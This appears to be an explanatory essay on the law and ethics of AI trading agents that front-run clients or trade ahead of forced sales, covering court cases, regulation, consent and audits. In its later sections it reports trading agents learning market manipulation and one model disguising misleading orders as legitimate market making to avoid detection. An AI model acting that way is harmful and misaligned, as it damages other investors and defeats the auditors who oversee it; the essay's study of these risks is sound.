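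A jury convicted Johnson of fraud in 2017, and he served two years in prison. Prosecutors had argued both that he misused Cairn's confidential information and that he deprived Cairn of information about the price by misleading it about how HSBC would trade. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that depriving someone of such information was not a valid basis for fraud. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ordered the lower court to grant Johnson's petition to undo his conviction, because the jury had probably relied on the second argument.

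The ruling doesn't make all pre-hedging legal. In *Johnson v. United States*, Calabresi (2025) wrote for the court that there was a strong inference that Johnson had pushed up the 3 pm price on purpose. But to prove that he misused confidential information, prosecutors had to show a relationship of trust, and the contract stated that HSBC was not acting as Cairn's adviser. They also had to show that HSBC used the information in a way that was not permitted, but the trader who bought the pounds testified that he had traded as usual.

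Calabresi contrasted currency dealers like HSBC, which trade for themselves, with brokers who buy on a client's behalf for a commission. A broker who trades ahead of such a client is front-running illegally. The stockbroker in the opening example would therefore have a weaker defence than Johnson did, even if its agent had better motives.

The jury also had to find that Johnson used the information for his own benefit, in a way that could harm Cairn. A broker that gave away all its agent's profits might escape that kind of fraud charge, unless a court counted avoiding a loss as a benefit, but it would still break FINRA's rules.

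### Who is responsible for what an agent learns

If a broker's agent learned front-running by itself, as Byrd's agent learned spoofing, prosecutors might struggle to find a person who intended it. How much this matters depends on what intent, if any, the rule requires them to prove.

| Rule | State of mind required | If nobody planned the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 5270 | Private knowledge of the client's order, but no intent to harm | The broker can still break the rule |
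| Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Hard to prove unless someone ignored an obvious risk |
| Section 9(a)(2) | The purpose of getting others to trade | Hard to prove |
| EU and UK bans on misleading signals and artificial prices | None, outside criminal cases | The firm can be liable for the effect |

A program isn't a legal person, so regulators and courts must hold the firm or its staff responsible. A trader who sees that the agent regularly sells ahead of clients and leaves it running has chosen that strategy. Staff who gave the agent client orders, rewarded it only for profit and never checked its trades might also be reckless.

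The agent's training records can be evidence for either side. They may show that the firm penalised the agent for trading ahead of clients, or that it saw the problem in testing and did nothing. If the firm rewarded the agent for keeping a share near a chosen price, the records would show that the firm meant to influence the price. That could help regulators prove manipulation, even if the firm's motives were good.

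Rules on automated trading avoid some of these problems because they require supervision regardless of the firm's intent. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. Brokers must control these checks themselves, and each broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

The EU requires firms to test their trading algorithms, set limits on them, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Firms must also prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market or being used for market abuse. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for these duties. Britain has similar rules.

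A firm can therefore break its supervision duties even if nobody intended the agent's strategy. A limit on order size won't catch an agent that trades ahead of clients in small amounts. To detect that, the firm would have to compare the times of the agent's trades with those of client orders.

Regulators are still working out how AI affects brokers' duties. In 2026, FINRA asked firms what generative AI means for their duty to get clients the best available terms, with comments due by 25 September, according to Mondaq.

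### A fraud case about the order of trades on Ethereum

In the first American criminal case to centre on MEV, or profit from the order of transactions, prosecutors alleged that the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno tricked trading bots on Ethereum and took $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023. They allegedly exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the computers that approve Ethereum's blocks.

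The brothers stood trial for wire fraud and related crimes. Prosecutors argued, against the defence, that the brothers could be guilty even if they didn't realise their actions were illegal, DL News reported. The judge declared a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree. Prosecutors asked for a second trial, and the brothers asked the judge to acquit them.

On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found that prosecutors had presented no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that mattered to the transaction (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). The brothers had sent false data to a relay, a service that passes blocks to the computers that approve them. But because of a bug, the false data did not affect what the relay did (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second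 Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

Prosecutors generally can't appeal if a jury fails to agree and the judge then acquits the defendant for lack of evidence. The brothers were accused of exploiting bots, not of trading ahead of ordinary users, so the ruling doesn't settle whether ordinary sandwich trades are legal. Clarke also noted that the trades did not take place "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", so the decision offers little help to an agent on a stock exchange. She left open whether the brothers had broken laws they weren't charged under.

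## Who is wronged, and who is protected, when an agent trades first?

The law on front-running mainly protects a broker's clients. But an agent that trades ahead of a forced sale also affects the seller, other investors, and people who own no shares. Whether it wrongs any of them depends on whose information it uses, who bears the losses, and what happens to its profit.

An agent might sell before an expected forced sale and buy back during it. The moral objections depend on whether it relies on a client's confidential order or only on public data, and on whether it gives up what it earns.

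### The case for letting agents intervene

Crashes can harm people who never traded. In a research proposal reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, the computer scientist Michael Wellman notes that the 2008 financial crisis cost trillions of dollars in lost output and displaced millions of people. Someone who loses their job because their employer's bank failed had no say in how the bank invested. If an agent could prevent such a crisis at a small cost to traders, banning it would protect traders at the expense of workers. The case for allowing the agent is much weaker for a crash like the one in May 2010, when share-index futures recovered within half an hour.

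Prices can also collapse before a committee can meet. Roncella and Ferrero (2021), in *The Ethics of Financial Market Making and Its Implications for High-Frequency Trading*, argue that extra buyers matter more in a stressed market than in a normal one. Drawing on Aristotle, they judge a financial practice by whether it serves the wider economy and whether traders intend it to. By this standard, an agent built to buy during a crash is better than a high-frequency trader that leaves the market when conditions worsen.

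A profitable agent also needs no public money, but its profits may come from other traders. In laboratory markets run by Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2022), robots that traded on price differences between two linked markets brought the prices closer together, but their gains reduced human traders' earnings. Only the robot that supplied liquidity moved prices closer to fundamental value.

*Front‐Running and Market Quality* models who loses when front-runners enter a market. In the model, speculators lose heavily while passive investors are relatively unharmed, which may reassure ordinary savers. But front-running has little effect on market quality in the model, so the speculators' losses bring little public benefit.

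### Betraying a client

In the 100-share example, early selling raises the client's proceeds if price impact is temporary. Even then, a broker wrongs the client if its agent used the client's order without permission. The client shared the order so that the broker could carry it out, but the broker used it to take a risk on the client's behalf. If the impact had been permanent, the client would have lost money. Even if the broker gives away the profit, it has still denied the client the choice of whether to take that risk.

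Roncella and Ferrero add that front-running damages the trust that trading requires and makes research into companies less rewarding. Clients who distrusted their brokers might hide their orders better, which would give potential buyers less time to prepare for a large sale.

Dealers who trade on their own account owe their clients less. In its response to IOSCO's consultation on pre-hedging, the industry association GFMA (2025) stressed that dealers and clients negotiate at arm's length. It compared pre-hedging to just-in-time manufacturing, in which a firm buys parts shortly before it needs them. But pre-hedging can raise the price the client pays, which a manufacturer's purchase of parts doesn't normally do. If a client has agreed to buy currency at the 3 pm price, a dealer that buys just before 3 pm can push that price up.

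An agent that uses only public data betrays no client, but it can still harm forced sellers.

### Did the forced sellers agree?

Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, argue that investors consent to a market's public rules by choosing to trade there, since those who dislike the rules can stay away on any day. They use this argument to defend even some misleading orders, which they compare to bluffing in poker.

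A forced seller can't choose to stay out of the market on the day of the sale. A hedge fund that signed a margin agreement arguably accepted this risk when it borrowed. That argument is weaker for a member of a pension scheme whose managers borrowed, or for a saver whose fund has to sell because other investors withdrew. It doesn't apply at all to a worker who owns no shares but loses a job in the crash. Cooper and colleagues call a market voluntary only if its participants bear all its costs, and a market doesn't meet that condition if its crash destroys such workers' jobs.

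Investors might still accept the agent if they had to decide before knowing who would be forced to sell. Suppose one of 100 investors, chosen at random, will be forced to sell. The agent saves each of the others $5 but costs the forced seller $250. Each investor expects to gain 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $250, or $2.45, so someone who cares only about the average outcome would accept.

Roncella and Ferrero report that the legal scholar McNamara rejects this kind of reasoning because it permits sacrificing some people for the greater good. They also report that Angel and McCabe defended fast traders' paid speed advantages with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. Rawls thought people in that situation would give priority to whoever ended up worst off. By that standard, the investors would reject the agent unless it compensated the forced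 seller.

If the agent earned $250 and paid it to the forced seller, nobody would be worse off. If it donated the money to charity instead, the seller would still be $250 short, so giving up the profit doesn't by itself compensate the seller.

Compensation becomes harder when losses spread to other holders. In the earlier example where anticipators waited too long to buy back, they earned 750. The first holder received 500 less than it would have without them. The second holder had to sell 50 shares at 82.5 each instead of the 90 they would otherwise have been worth, a loss of 375. Even if the anticipators gave up their whole profit, they would be 125 short of covering these two losses.

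If an agent steadies the price during a forced sale, other investors who hoped to buy cheaply may pay more, but they lose only a discount that the seller never owed them.

### Private power over a public price

In a 2017 paper on the ethics of autonomous trading agents, Wellman and the finance professor Uday Rajan focused on arbitrage agents, which exploit price differences between markets. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, ranks these agents by how aggressively they behave. The mildest search for existing price differences. More aggressive agents move prices to widen the differences or create new ones, and the most aggressive deliberately subvert markets.

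An agent that trades ahead of forced sales can move up this scale without changing its method. Most of the sales it anticipates would have happened anyway when the loop gain is low, but when the gain is high, as it was for SK Hynix in mid-2026, the agent causes many of those sales, even if its owner asked it only to predict them.

A stabilising agent moves the price on purpose. If it keeps a share at $98 instead of $96, buyers pay sellers $2 more per share. Any large order can move the price, but here one firm is choosing the price it thinks everyone should face. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank of England made similar choices, but they had public mandates. A firm answers mainly to its owners, even if it gives up its profit. Keeping the agent small would limit the firm's power, but an agent too small to influence the price couldn't stop a crash.

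In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) also warned that the firms with the most data could gain extraordinary advantages from AI. Only a few of these firms might therefore be able to steady prices.

Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, note that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted. If we question that system, we can find ways to reduce forced sales without giving any firm the power to trade first. For example, regulators could lower the multiples that leveraged funds are allowed to promise.

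### Expecting a rescue

Moral hazard means that people take more risk when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss. Suppose an investor with $100 fears a 20 per cent fall in share prices. The investor can borrow to hold up to $500 of shares without risking a loss of more than $100. If everyone expects an agent to limit the fall to 10 per cent, the investor can hold $1,000. But if the agent fails and prices fall by 20 per cent, the investor loses $200, and the lender may have to bear $100 of that.

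An agent that returns its profit to a forced seller can encourage more borrowing. Having to accept a lower price in exchange for help gives the seller a reason to borrow less, and returning the money removes that reason. The Bank of England charged for its help in 2022 by buying gilts only at a discount.

| Objection | If the agent gives up its profit | If the agent uses only public data |
|---|---|---|
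| It betrays a client | Remains, unless the client agreed | Disappears |
| It imposes losses on forced sellers | Disappears only if the money fully compensates them | Remains |
| It gives a firm power over prices | Remains | Remains |
| It encourages others to borrow | Remains, and may become stronger | Remains |

### When the forecast is wrong

A firm doesn't always lose money when its agent makes a mistake. Suppose a share trades at 100, each share sold permanently lowers the price by 0.1, and each share bought raises it by the same amount. An agent wrongly predicts a large forced sale and sells 50 shares at an average of 97.5, taking the price to 95. That triggers a margin call for another investor, who sells 50 shares at an average of 92.5. The agent then buys back its 50 shares at the same average price, and its firm makes a profit of 250.

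The agent sold at an average of 97.5, so it earned 250, while the other investor is 375 worse off than if the price had stayed at 100. The sale the agent predicted never happened, but its records show a fall, a forced sale and a profit. A learning agent rewarded for profit would become more likely to repeat the mistake.

Kumar describes a 2012 error that mostly hurt the firm responsible. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. Those losses gave Knight a strong reason to stop the program quickly, whereas the owner of the agent in the example might not notice anything wrong.

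It may also be unclear whom to blame. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) trained an agent with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful strategies. The agent learned that manipulating prices was the best strategy in a simulated market, although Mizuta had not intended this. Laws generally assume that people make the decisions, which leaves a gap in accountability that Wellman calls an "AI loophole".

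Boddington and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to act intentionally. Even without an answer, the people who deploy an agent can be morally responsible for what it does. They choose its goal and its data, and they can foresee from experiments like Mizuta's what it might learn. They can't simply prevent it from learning how its trades affect prices, because an agent needs that knowledge to stabilise prices as well as to discover how to manipulate them.

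Euronews (2025) reported a proposal to build circuit breakers into trading agents to stop them before they risk manipulating the market. The breakers would limit the damage from an agent that keeps selling by mistake but, like a kill switch, could deepen a crash by stopping an agent that was buying.

### Should the agent disclose its purpose?

Investors can't meaningfully consent to an agent they don't know about, but disclosing it makes it easier for other firms to work out its strategy and copy it or trade against it. Cooper and colleagues point out that firms already study each other's orders for this purpose.

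Suppose an agent announces that it will buy 50 shares at 95. A rival buys 50 shares at 95.10. If the price rises to 97, the rival makes a total profit of 95. If the price starts to fall, the rival sells to the agent at 95 and loses only 5 in total. The agent then tends to get the shares only when the price is about to fall further.

Keeping quiet about an order's purpose isn't necessarily deceptive. Cooper and colleagues distinguish bluffing from playing with marked cards that only one player can read. A stabilising agent's offer to buy is genuine, and anyone can accept it. Secretly using a client's order is closer to playing with marked cards. A firm would also deceive investors if it promised to support a price while secretly selling.

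A firm could announce in advance what its agent is for, how much it may trade and who will pay for its mistakes. It could show each trade to an auditor immediately and publish the trades later. Investors would then know the agent existed, but rivals would have less chance to exploit a particular order. Rivals might still learn the agent's trading patterns from the published trades.

Alternatively, a program could estimate the day's forced sales and publish the forecast to everyone at the same time, without trading. Wellman proposed similar public arbitrage bots that would warn people about what private AI systems might be finding. Publishing the forecast would avoid giving one firm control over the price, but it would help only if enough buyers had money to spare. In Korea, traders could already calculate the leveraged funds' orders, and prices still appear to have overshot.

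### Permission, audits and profits

A broker needs a client's permission to use that client's order. According to The Full FX, IOSCO wants dealers who pre-hedge to ask for consent at the start of the relationship. But a client who agreed years ago may not want the dealer to trade ahead of an urgent sale today, and withdrawing consent just before the sale could warn the dealer that it was coming.

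An agent that uses public data can't ask permission from everyone who might be forced to sell. A regulator could license the agent on the public's behalf, which would give some legitimacy to its firm's influence over prices. But the licence would be valuable, and Cooper and colleagues warn that firms have a strong incentive to shape trading rules in their own favour.

A regulator would also have to consider the combined effect of all the licensed agents. Moore & Van Allen's *Summary of IOSCO's Pre-Hedging Final Report* describes a similar concern that a client may get a worse price if several dealers pre-hedge the same request. In the 100-share example, one agent that sells 50 shares early smooths the fall, but three agents that each sell 50 early make the price overshoot.

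An independent auditor could check for mistakes and misconduct. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit risk limits, independent monitoring and records that investigators can use after a trade. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a prudent trading strategy should stay within its expected range of behaviour under constant monitoring, keep its losses acceptable, and reliably earn more than it costs. An agent that sometimes loses money to protect the public might fail the last test. The auditor would also need to measure harm to others, because an agent that preys on forced sellers could pass all three.

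Order records may not show what an agent has learned. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to place misleading orders and disguise them as legitimate market making. An auditor should therefore also test the agent in simulated crises and check what its owner rewards it for. In Wellman's studies, manipulation became less effective when the manipulator tried to avoid detection, but he wasn't sure this would always be the case.

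Making the firm give up its profit would weaken its incentive to cause forced sales. IOSCO said in its consultation that its recommendations did not require firms to share all their pre-hedging gains with clients, according to The Full FX's *IOSCO Publishes Pre-Hedging Consultation*. Linklaters' *IOSCO finalises guidance on pre-hedging* notes that the final report left out detailed guidance on sharing those gains.

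A firm that surrendered its gains but kept its losses would need another source of money. It might also profit from shares it already held. If it owned a million shares and its agent raised the price by $2, the firm would be $2 million richer on paper even if it gave up everything the agent earned. Any rule on surrendering profits would have to cover the firm's other holdings.

The surrendered money could go into a fund for people harmed by the agent's trades. Regulators could use account records to find those who had to sell after the agent pushed the price down, but they would need to estimate which of them would have had to sell anyway.
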